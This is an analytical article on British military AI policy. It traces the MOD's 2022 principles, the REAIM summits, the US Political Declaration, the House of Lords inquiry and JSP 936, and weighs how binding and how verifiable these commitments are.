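# The United Kingdom, the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration on military AI

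## UK defence AI policy before the first summit, to 2022

Since 2023 the United Kingdom has endorsed four international texts on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces. Three are outcome documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series begun by the Netherlands and South Korea: the Call to Action (The Hague, February 2023), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024) and the Pathways to Action (A Coruña, Spain, February 2026). The fourth is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States unveiled it at the Hague summit and issued a revised version that November, when the South China Morning Post listed Britain among the countries endorsing it. Endorsing any of the four expresses political support but creates no legal duty. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had published its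 own policy on military AI eight months before the Hague summit, and that policy is the baseline for judging what the endorsements changed.

### Political declarations and treaties

A treaty creates obligations under international law, and if a state breaks them, the other parties may demand a remedy. In the UK, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. A political declaration is not legally binding, and the government does not have to lay it before Parliament. Governments agree a text and each announces its support. A state that later ignores the declaration risks only embarrassment and the displeasure of allies. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the US-led declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus rather than a binding treaty or a detailed scheme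 of regulation.

States choose the weaker form largely because it is quick and because those that disagree can stay out but cannot block the others. By contrast, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, works by consensus. In November 2026 a clear majority of its members backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority made concessions through a week of talks until Russia refused even the word "negotiate". The members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is unsettled. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), countries now have two years to suggest rules, which may turn out to be optional.

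Non-binding wording still matters to governments. During the talks on a 2022 political declaration about explosive weapons in populated areas, the UK objected to the verb "restrict", arguing that others might read it as requiring precautions beyond existing law.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Since 2012, the US government has defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a similar definition in 2021, as Enemark noted in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a House of Lords committee. Military AI is a far larger category. The Political Declaration uses the term "military AI capabilities" for all of it, from payroll and logistics to decision support and weapons.

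A British example shows how much lies outside the narrower category. In May 2021, on an exercise in Estonia, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out a machine-learning engine that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help them plan. The MOD reported that the engine saved significant time compared with the human team and produced results that were as good or better. Although the engine is not a weapon, a planning tool can influence whom a commander attacks and when.

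By 2022 the UN had a forum for autonomous weapons but none for other military uses of AI. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons consists of a general framework and five protocols, each dealing with a particular kind of weapon, so it was an obvious forum for a campaign against "killer robots". States began discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) there in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts, the LAWS expert group, in 2016. Software for planning, intelligence analysis or recruitment is not a weapon, so no weapons convention covers it. Outside the UN, the UK already worked on AI ethics and skills with its allies in NATO and in the AI Partnership for Defense, a US-led group of 16 like-minded countries of which it was a founding member. The first REAIM summit was much broader, with representatives from 100 countries.

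### The Defence AI Strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) published two documents on 15 June 2022. The longer, the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, is mostly about getting AI into use. The MOD feared that Britain would fall behind. It expected future fighting to leave less time for decisions and often to require responses at machine speed, and it thought the more than 200 AI research programmes then under way in defence were a promising start but too slow. The strategy set four objectives: to make the MOD "AI ready" through better skills and data; to adopt AI "at pace and scale"; to strengthen the British companies and universities that supply it; and to shape the development of AI abroad in the interests of security, stability and democratic values.

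The summits belong under the last of these. The MOD promised to encourage other countries to publish their own approaches, to work on codes of conduct and confidence-building measures, and to talk to potential adversaries as well as friends. It said it was open to new reporting or verification mechanisms, and that international systems must be able to hold violators to account, which a non-binding declaration cannot do. It also promised to keep British nuclear weapons under human political control, however the UK used AI in its strategic systems.

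The MOD alone is responsible for AI policy within defence. Its Head Office sets policy and strategy, a Defence AI and Autonomy Unit writes the frameworks for development and use, and the second permanent secretary, one of the department's most senior civil servants, oversees AI ethics. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) handles diplomacy, and its disarmament mission in Geneva represents the UK in arms-control talks there. In the strategy, the MOD therefore gave itself a supporting role in the government's regulatory diplomacy, supplying technical and scientific expertise. The FCDO can negotiate a commitment on military AI but cannot carry it out, because only the MOD buys the systems, trains the operators and reviews the weapons.

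### The five principles

The companion document, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), sets out five ethical principles. The MOD drew them up with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on trustworthy uses of data. The work took 18 months and involved more than 100 experts and other interested parties, including critics of defence, according to CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The principles apply to every use of AI in defence, from the back office to the battlefield, and do not change existing legal duties.

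Human-centricity requires the MOD to assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. These people include the targets of military action as well as staff and civilians. The MOD should give priority to human life and wellbeing while taking account of military necessity. It holds that using a system may be wrong if the harms outweigh the benefits, and that there may be a strong ethical case for using one that leads to better outcomes.

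Under the principle of responsibility, identified people must answer for each element of a system from development to decommissioning, including the parts that outside suppliers build. The MOD came closest to a flat prohibition here, allowing no deployment or use without clear lines of accountability. The designated "duty holder", who carries the risk, should not accept that role unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the danger.

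Operators need to know what a system is for, where it should not be used and how it may fail, in as much detail as their role requires. Some machine-learning systems are "black boxes", whose workings even their makers cannot fully explain. The MOD requires an audit of either these systems or their outputs, to a level that satisfies whoever is formally accountable. Suppliers, allies and civilians should also have a suitable understanding of the systems, as far as national security permits.

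Bias and harm mitigation requires those in charge to look for unintended harms and reduce them "wherever possible". Skewed training data may lead a system to treat one group of people worse than another, and a system may behave unpredictably when used in a new setting. The remedies include curating data carefully, setting performance thresholds, and applying strict criteria before using an existing system in a different setting.

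Finally, reliability means that a system performs as expected within set limits and is secure against attack, and that the MOD keeps testing those limits as the system learns or changes setting. The CDEI gave a slightly stronger version in its summary of the same day, adding the word "safe" and calling for regular monitoring and audit.

Nearly all of this concerns procedure. The principles set out what a project team should assess, whom it should name and what it should test, but they expressly prohibit hardly any uses of AI. The MOD generally decides whether the team has done enough. An advisory panel of outside and official experts could comment on the policy but had no power to make decisions.

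### Context-appropriate human involvement

The MOD went further on weapons, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, and calling weapons without it "not acceptable". It also said that the UK possessed no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

Live supervision is one way to meet this standard, and having people set limits on the system beforehand is another, so a person need not approve every shot. The MOD's example in 2022 was a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. To defend the ship, a system may have to detect the threat and open fire faster than any human could react, so a rule requiring live human approval would make the defence too slow.

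The UK Government (2024) later explained in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* that an engagement at sea, or the use of a high-speed defensive air system, might justify more autonomous functioning than would be appropriate in a complex urban environment. The relevant factors include the system's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks in its behaviour. An incoming missile over open water is hard to mistake for anything else, and few civilians are usually nearby. In a city, fighters and civilians share the same streets, and telling them apart may depend on details that sensors record badly.

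On this account, human involvement covers every point in a system's life at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit what it does. These points include testing and operator training before use, setting parameters and monitoring performance during use, and investigations and updates afterwards. The broad definition makes sense because a commander who relies on a badly tested system does not control it just by being able to press a button. But some human judgement has gone into every weapon ever made, so the standard rules anything out only if somebody specifies how much judgement is enough, and at which point.

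A member of the House of Lords asked how the MOD planned to elaborate the concept so that officials and officers would have operational guidance. In September 2022 Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, replied that officials and military colleagues were still exploring how to deliver the policy, and that this would include elaborating the phrase further (Goldie, 2022, *Autonomous Weapons*). The MOD's internal rules, JSP 936, followed in November 2024.

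### Weapons reviews and the case for existing law

New weapons were already subject to legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Goldie said that the UK's reviews are carried out by serving military lawyers on the staff of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the MOD's in-house think tank. Their assessment then feeds into the instructions for using the weapon.

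AI makes the review procedure somewhat harder to apply because a system that keeps learning, unlike a shell, may behave differently a year after its review. The UK Government acknowledged this problem in 2024. It described reviews as iterative and said a new one would be appropriate if an update materially changed a weapon. Article 36 is also limited to weapons, means and methods of warfare. That plainly excludes payroll software, but it is debatable whether Article 36 covers a program that recommends targets to a human commander.

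The reviews are based on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The MOD relies on four of its principles, which require forces to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects (distinction), use only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires (necessity), inflict no needless suffering (humanity), and refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). In its strategy, the MOD called this law "the most appropriate way of regulating new means and methods of warfare", because it addresses effects rather than any particular technology.

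On this view, the UK needed no new treaty, but it wanted states to spell out what existing law already forbids by agreeing on the characteristics that would make a weapon inherently unable to comply with it. The UK named the LAWS expert group as its "primary avenue" for that discussion.

On the day of publication, Richard Moyes objected in Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* (2022), on behalf of the UK members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the provision on weapons reviews. Moyes, its managing director, also sat on the MOD's AI ethics panel, though according to the MOD the panel had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

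Moyes welcomed the MOD's acceptance that there is a line machines should not cross, and that ethics as well as law should help to place it. He also welcomed its decision to drop an older definition under which a system counted as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent". That test was so demanding that it directed concern towards machines that may never exist. But the MOD had not said where the line was. Article 36 objected that "context-appropriate human involvement" could mean "almost anything", and the public had to trust the military to decide what was appropriate.

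The group thought the policy should have required people to control how long an autonomous system operates and over what area, because nobody can judge its likely effects without that control. It also thought the policy should have required them to understand the "target profile", the pattern that triggers an attack, and so what the system might hit by mistake. The MOD had also left open whether a machine may identify human beings and fire on them automatically, which the Red Cross had urged states to reject. A majority of states in the UN talks already wanted new law, but the UK was among those refusing to support a mandate to negotiate it.

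The MOD said it had left the standard open because it wanted to judge the degree of autonomy case by case, and because limits set at the outset would probably be arbitrary and soon obsolete. It had also mentioned operational parameters as a means of control, which goes some way towards limits on time and area, but it did not say which parameters a weapon must have. An outsider cannot check a case-by-case judgement without knowing either the cases or the criteria, so the criticism seems right on the text of June 2022. Article 36 also predicted that the UK would probably soon tie itself to initiatives led by the United States, in the UN talks and possibly beyond them, and by February 2023 the United States had one to offer.

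## The Hague summit and the US Political Declaration, 2023

The United States presented its Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit, which the Dutch foreign and defence ministries ran in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The idea for the summit went back to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament asking the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The summit covered all military uses of AI.

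### The summit and the Call to Action

The Dutch government said some 2,000 delegates attended from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. The organisers' tweet, reproduced by Gizmodo, gave a figure of 2,500 people from 100 countries. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reported that 80 states, many represented by ministers, took part in a closed meeting on the second day. The MOD's later figure of 100 countries therefore probably counts the nationalities of everyone who attended, rather than the governments that took part. The hosts had not invited Russia.

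The rest of the programme was open, with about 25 panels over the two days. Speakers spent the most time on human control and on how people and machines work together. Some doubted the whole approach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether talk of "responsible AI" would inevitably fail to prevent unethical uses.

The *REAIM Call to Action* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), the text that governments agreed, has 25 numbered points. Sixteen are mostly observations and nine are appeals to states, companies and researchers. The endorsers recognise that adopting AI too slowly may put a country at a military disadvantage, and that adopting it before enough testing may cause accidental harm. They say that military users should sufficiently understand a system's characteristics, including possible biases in its data. They also stress human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations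 due to constraints in time and capacities". They come closest to a promise about conduct in point 6, where they undertake to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI.

The Call to Action does not contain the words "weapon", "autonomous" or "international humanitarian law", although it refers several times to international law in general. Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* that human rights experts and academics complained at once that the statement was not binding and did not address concerns such as AI-guided drones. The appeals gave the UK little to do, since in point 19 the endorsers invite states to develop national strategies and principles on responsible military AI, and the MOD had published both in June 2022.

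The Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) lists 57 endorsers of the text, including the UK. Press reports gave higher figures, with DutchNews reporting 60 and Reuters more than 60.

China endorsed the Call to Action alongside the United States, France and the UK, so Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not. India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse the Call. Israel and Austria are not on the list of endorsers either.

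### The British delegation

Most of what is known about the UK's part comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023), which contains the minutes of a meeting held two months after the summit. On 19 April Air Vice-Marshal David Arthurton, the MOD's director of strategy and military digitisation, told the panel, which had advised on the five ethical principles, how the summit had gone. Stephen Lillie of the FCDO was also in the delegation, so both departments took part. Their objective was "to position the UK as a thoughtful, leading voice".

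The delegation's main event was a workshop on the British approach to AI in defence, built around the principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Sixty people filled the room and, according to the minutes, the debate was engaged. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford academic on the panel, mentioned that Spanish and Italian articles had covered the UK's approach.

Arthurton also told the panel that the summit had produced two declarations, one led by the Dutch and one by the Americans, the latter on "rules of the road" for AI. The MOD redacted the next passage of the published minutes, which resume with a remark that it was considering a display of its progress "one year on" to show off British thought leadership. The minutes therefore don't show what officials thought of the American text in April 2023, or whether they already planned to endorse it. The MOD also redacted several comments from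 the discussion. One is missing everything before the word "but", after which the speaker described the individual panels and workshops as interesting and useful.

In February 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence told the House of Lords that the UK had "played a prominent role" at The Hague. The minutes show that the UK delegation had a clear purpose and a well-attended workshop. Their visible parts contain nothing about the drafting of the Call to Action, so they are not evidence that the UK shaped the text it endorsed.

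### What an endorsing state takes on

The American declaration was more specific than the Call to Action, and neither text refers to the other. The version the United States unveiled on 16 February consisted of twelve practices that drew on principles the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", and an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty. At the end of October the State Department had still announced no endorsing countries, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. Meanwhile, American diplomats negotiated a revised version with other governments.

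That version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of November 2023, fills two pages. Its endorsers understand AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and autonomy as a spectrum on which a system operates without further human intervention once someone has activated it. All military use of AI must comply with applicable international law, and its use in operations must fall within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Ten measures follow, lettered A to J. In plain words, states should:

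- **A.** have their armed forces adopt these principles and put them into practice;
- **B.** take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep the use of AI within international law, and consider how AI might help to protect civilians;
- **C.** have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications, including weapons;
- **D.** take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias;
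- **E.** ensure that relevant personnel take appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use AI;
- **F.** use methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own defence staff can follow and audit;
- **G.** train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking;
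- **H.** give each system explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them;
- **I.** test safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life, and check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features;
- **J.** put safeguards in place against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves.

The Declaration's meaning depends a good deal on its adjectives. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary by Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks (2023), is the fullest guide to them. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration, but Jenks, a law professor who advises the US Army, did not. They wrote partly to promote the Declaration, so their reading is good evidence of what the American drafters meant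 and weaker evidence of what the British or Japanese government thought it was agreeing to.

"Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the ten measures. Steene and Jenks explain it as a sliding scale, with more rigorous testing and stricter safeguards where a failure would have worse consequences. A text that covers both payroll software and missiles can hardly avoid such a word, but each state decides for itself where on the scale a system belongs. The word also loosens measure B. Steene and Jenks count training in the law of armed conflict and arrangements for reporting violations among the possible "appropriate steps", so on their reading a government might satisfy the measure for a given system without a legal review.

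The drafters wrote "unintended" bias because armed forces want some biases. Software that screens candidates for promotion, for example, might be designed to favour air defence specialists or people who speak a useful language. They chose "minimise" because nobody can eliminate unintended bias. Measure E refers to "relevant" personnel because different people build, field and operate a system, and the duty of care falls on those involved.

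The measures are limited in other ways. Measure C applies to development and deployment but not to use, which Steene and Jenks say measures B, E and G cover. The auditors in measure F are a state's own defence personnel, and the commentary states that nobody outside the defence establishment needs to be able to inspect anything. None of the ten measures prohibits a particular weapon or requires a person to approve an attack.

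The measures say what states "should" do, and six commitments then set out what endorsing states "will" do. They will implement the measures. They will make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" about implementation. They will support other appropriate efforts towards responsible and lawful use, and keep discussing the subject among themselves. They will also promote effective implementation and refine or add to the measures. Finally, they will promote the measures to the rest of the world without prejudice to talks in other forums, a reservation that protects the LAWS expert group.

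The commitment to make information public matters most to people outside government because it is the easiest for them to check. But it sets no deadline or format and names no body to receive the information, and the word "appropriate" lets each government decide how much to release.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

Other governments' agreement required changes to the February text, which Inside Unmanned Systems printed in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The practice on human control over the use of nuclear weapons was removed, and the twelfth practice, on continuing discussions, moved to the list of commitments. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, by CNAS researcher Michael Depp, describes the commitment to discussions as abandoned, which is not quite right. The revised text did drop a sentence saying that states should discuss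 how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI, a question of some weight for arms exporters such as the UK.

Several revisions strengthened the text. It now included a reference to automation bias and the suggestion that AI might improve the protection of civilians. Development methods now had to be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable. On bias, "deliberate steps" became "proactive steps", which Depp took to mean that states should deal with the problem before it appears. But the new wording may simply follow NATO, which uses "proactive" where the Pentagon uses "deliberate", as the texts that Steene and Jenks quote side by side show.

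Depp judged all the changes except the nuclear one to be improvements or very minor, which seems generous. In February, states were to take "effective steps" so that they would "only" use AI consistently with their legal obligations. By November, negotiators had changed "effective" to "appropriate" and dropped "only". They also cut "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the duty of care, although measure G still refers to informed judgements by trained users. They turned the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system from a design requirement into an example of a possible safeguard. States had been meant to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for their armed forces, but now had only to adopt and implement the Declaration's own. The UK lost nothing by this last change because it had already published its principles, but the change removed modest pressure on governments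 that had published none.

### How the UK came to endorse the Declaration

The UK first appears as an endorser on 1 November 2023, in the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). The White House listed 31 countries that had joined the United States in endorsing the Declaration, including the UK but not the two REAIM hosts. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit, a UK-hosted meeting on the risks of the most advanced AI, but the military announcement was not made there. *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails for Military AI* (2023) records that Harris gave her speech on AI policy at the US embassy in London that day.

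The AGORA database of AI policy documents, in its entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), dates the revised text to 9 November, though the first endorsers had presumably seen the wording before then. On 13 November the US State Department announced that the Declaration was going into effect with 45 endorsers besides the United States. The UK is on that list too, according to the department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and the Netherlands and South Korea had joined by then.

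The United States made both announcements. No British statement from the time has been found on the UK government's website, in Hansard (the record of parliamentary debates) or in written parliamentary questions. Australia, by contrast, announced its own decision to join on 3 November in the Department of Defence's *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (2023), issued in the names of three ministers, including the deputy prime minister.

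The UK may have issued no press release because ministers were busy with their own summit that week. But the MOD also left out the Declaration in February 2024, when it gave the House of Lords examples of the UK's international work on responsible military AI. Those examples included the Hague summit, the AI Partnership for Defense and NATO's AI strategy. States that endorse the Declaration promise to make their commitment public. The text does not say who must publicise it, so a government could argue that being named on an American list is enough. Even so, the UK did little at first to publicise its endorsement, although it wanted to be a leading voice.

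### The case for and against

Without a British statement, the case for the Declaration has to come from Americans. Sasha Baker, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that it gave states a basis for common understanding and a community for exchanging best practice (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). The Declaration's breadth is an advantage because it covers the planning and intelligence software that the LAWS expert group cannot discuss.

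The US draft also gained support quickly, with 45 public supporters within nine months of its unveiling, whereas the LAWS expert group had been meeting since 2016 without agreeing even on a definition of its subject. The promised dialogue began in March 2024, when the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, but not the UK.

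However, no outside body verifies that states follow the Declaration. There are no inspections or reports to a common body, and each state's own staff do the auditing. A treaty would face part of the same difficulty, since software gives an inspector little to count, but it would allow one party to bring a legal complaint against another. The Declaration's broad qualifiers also make failures harder to prove. If an endorsing state fielded a poorly tested targeting program, its critics would have to show that the testing was not "appropriate", using information that the state had judged appropriate to release.

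Neither China nor Russia endorsed the Declaration. Russia had been excluded from the Hague summit, but China had endorsed the Call to Action there, which was less specific than the Declaration. By 13 November, 21 of the Call's 57 endorsers, including China, had not joined the Declaration. Analysts told Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, that China was more interested in multilateral talks than in agreeing to limit its military options.

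American outreach went beyond the usual allies. Singapore, Libya and Malawi endorsed the Declaration, as did Austria, which had not joined the Call to Action. Depp welcomed this but pointed out that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior", because it just writes down an existing norm. The UK was one of those governments and had published its own principles before the American draft existed.

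## The Lords inquiry, the Seoul summit and the MOD's rules, December 2023 to 2024

On 1 December 2023, a month after the UK endorsed the Political Declaration, a House of Lords committee published "Proceed with Caution", its report on British policy towards AI in weapons. The committee, chaired by Lord Lisvane, had begun work in January. It agreed in principle with the MOD's aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary issued the same day. The government replied on 21 February 2024.

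### The Lords' demands and the government's answers

The committee was surprised to find that the UK had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and it proposed two. It defined a "fully" autonomous weapon, much as the US does, as a system that can identify targets and attack them with lethal force unaided once activated. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification and interception. The MOD had told the inquiry that a narrow definition might soon go out of date and hinder international talks.

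In its reply, the UK Government refused to adopt any definition. It argued that people in the debate tend to treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, which would threaten British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's wording covered what a system could do at one stage of its life but ignored the controls at other stages. A ban based on that wording might therefore catch a weapon that never acted autonomously in practice.

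The Lords debated the reply in April 2024. The Earl of Minto, then a defence minister, argued that a definition or a new international instrument would benefit only the UK's enemies, Computer Weekly reported. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a committee member and former defence secretary, compared regulating weapons without defining them to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret. Another member, Lord Hamilton of Epsom, raised the example of Phalanx (Parallel Parliament, 2024), a gun that defends most major Royal Navy ships and can identify incoming targets and open fire automatically. Phalanx is arguably a fully autonomous weapon under the committee's wording, although the MOD says the UK has none. Even the Stop Killer Robots campaign told the committee that its demands did not apply to Phalanx.

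If the government had adopted a definition, it would have had to either count Phalanx as an autonomous weapon or explain why it did not. That would have been awkward but unlikely to lead to a ban. The United States has had an official definition since 2012 and has not accepted a ban.

The committee also demanded swift agreement on an "effective international instrument", binding or not, that would prohibit weapons unable to comply with international humanitarian law. The government answered that existing law was enough and that the LAWS expert group was the right forum. It pointed to draft articles on autonomous weapons that it had co-sponsored there in March 2023 and to a joint statement with 51 other states that May. It had also joined the consensus on a new mandate for the group to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether it would be binding.

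The government also cited the Hague summit and its work with allies, but not the Political Declaration. The UK's joint statement with 51 other states is easy to mistake for the Declaration, but it concerned only autonomous weapons.

The government met some of the committee's requests for openness. The committee had asked the MOD to publish the membership, terms of reference, agendas and minutes of its AI ethics panel, and an annual transparency report. The government accepted that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the panel's membership, its terms of reference and the minutes of its six meetings. The minutes were public by 24 May, according to the MOD's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). On regular transparency reports, the government promised only to examine options. It also saw no need to expand the panel's remit, which it said already covered autonomous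 weapons and the use of ethical principles in armed conflict.

The government accepted several of the committee's recommendations but changed little in response. The committee wanted "meaningful human control" in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon, and the government agreed but treated its own standard, context-appropriate human involvement, as equivalent. Minto told the Lords that the MOD would always have such involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The committee had also asked the government to show Parliament an effective system of weapons reviews, with thresholds that would trigger a new review of a weapon that keeps learning. The government described the system but gave no thresholds.

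Lisvane gave the reply "two cheers", welcoming its commitments on operator training and accountability but regretting that it did not explain how Parliament would hold ministers to account. Other committee members worried more about excessive caution. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces who declared advisory roles with three companies interested in defence AI, asked the minister not to let it inhibit progress. By contrast, Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) called the committee's conclusions "hardly radical" and its members products of the political and security establishment. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought the government had merely confirmed a course it had already chosen. They were right about the definition and the treaty, on which the committee had asked for a change of policy.

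### The endorsing states meet

The Declaration's endorsers held their first meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. Forty-six of the 54 states that had endorsed it by then took part, along with 14 observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The meeting was closed, which American officials saw as an advantage because governments could talk frankly about their difficulties.

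The states divided most of the ten measures among three working groups, which were to report to a second meeting the following year. The United States and Bahrain took "assurance", which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards (measures H to J). Canada and Portugal took "accountability", which covered care, documentation and training (E to G). Austria took "oversight", which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and bias (B to D).

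South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands were among the states that briefed the others on how they were carrying out the measures, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, an account by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the event. Neither account says whether the UK was among the 46. The UK led none of the groups, although the MOD was then finishing rules on many of the same subjects.

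### The Seoul summit and the Blueprint for Action

The UK had a more visible role in the REAIM process, co-hosting the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 with South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. Its commitment to REAIM thus continued under the Labour government, which had replaced the Conservatives that July.

The summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, had 61 supporters, compared with 57 on the Dutch government's list for the Call to Action. It deals more directly with weapons than the Call, which never mentioned them. The Blueprint refers expressly to international humanitarian law, and its endorsers encourage effective legal review procedures. They agree that responsibility can never pass to a machine and that AI must not help anyone spread weapons of mass destruction. They also call for appropriate human involvement in the development, deployment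 and use of military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.

That last formula suited the UK, whose own standard also spreads human involvement across a system's life and lets its degree vary. Both share a weakness, because nobody has specified how much involvement is appropriate. The Blueprint is also no more binding than the Call. The UK government had refused the Lords a definition and a treaty, and it could endorse the Blueprint without changing its position on either.

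### Nuclear weapons

The Blueprint also brought back human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a subject that negotiators had removed from the Political Declaration. In the Declaration's February 2023 draft, the United States had asked states to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment from the launch order to the warnings and advice that come before it. The UK had already used this wording with the United States and France in a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of the Declaration's endorsers have no nuclear weapons, so the measure would have required nothing of them.

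The Lords committee wanted to go further and asked the UK to lead efforts to prohibit AI altogether in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack and carry the order to respond. Lisvane acknowledged that machine learning might improve early warning and protect those systems from cyberattack. But AI would also leave less time for a decision, an enemy might poison its training data, and officials might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact.

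The government replied by repeating its 2022 pledge to keep British nuclear weapons under human political control, and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to make the same pledge. The pledge leaves the final decision to a politician but permits AI in the systems that supply the politician's information.

In Seoul, the endorsers of the Blueprint adopted the broader American wording. China objected to the nuclear passage and did not endorse the text, although it had endorsed the Call to Action the year before. Two months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement did not cover the information behind that decision, so it was closer to the British pledge than to the Blueprint. The third REAIM text, the Pathways to Action, does not mention nuclear weapons.

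### JSP 936

The government had promised the Lords that it would soon publish rules for putting its five ethical principles into practice. The Ministry of Defence issued them internally by May 2024 and published the first part that November as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets policy for the whole department, and this one uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended good practice.

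The rules cover target-recognition software, planning tools and language models used in human resources, but exclude web search, predictive text and low-risk office software. They also describe autonomy, nine months after the government declined to define autonomous weapons. Under this description, an autonomous system can pursue broad goals set by people and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. Existing machines can meet this description, whereas Article 36's *Lords AI committee* had placed the MOD's older definition in the realm of science fiction. However, the new description covers autonomous systems in general, and the MOD attached no limits on weapons to it.

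Each of the MOD's main budget-holding organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must ensure that every AI project in the organisation has suitable ethical assurance, and that someone takes over responsibility when a system passes from developers to users. The organisation's executive board must send the MOD's second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that can withstand an audit. Large or risky projects should also have an ethics manager and some independent check.

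A project team must assess ethical risk at the start and again whenever a material change alters it. The team considers how likely a harm is and how serious it would be, then gives the project one of five ratings: minor, moderate, major, severe or critical. The rating reflects "residual" risk, the risk that remains once the planned safeguards are working as intended.

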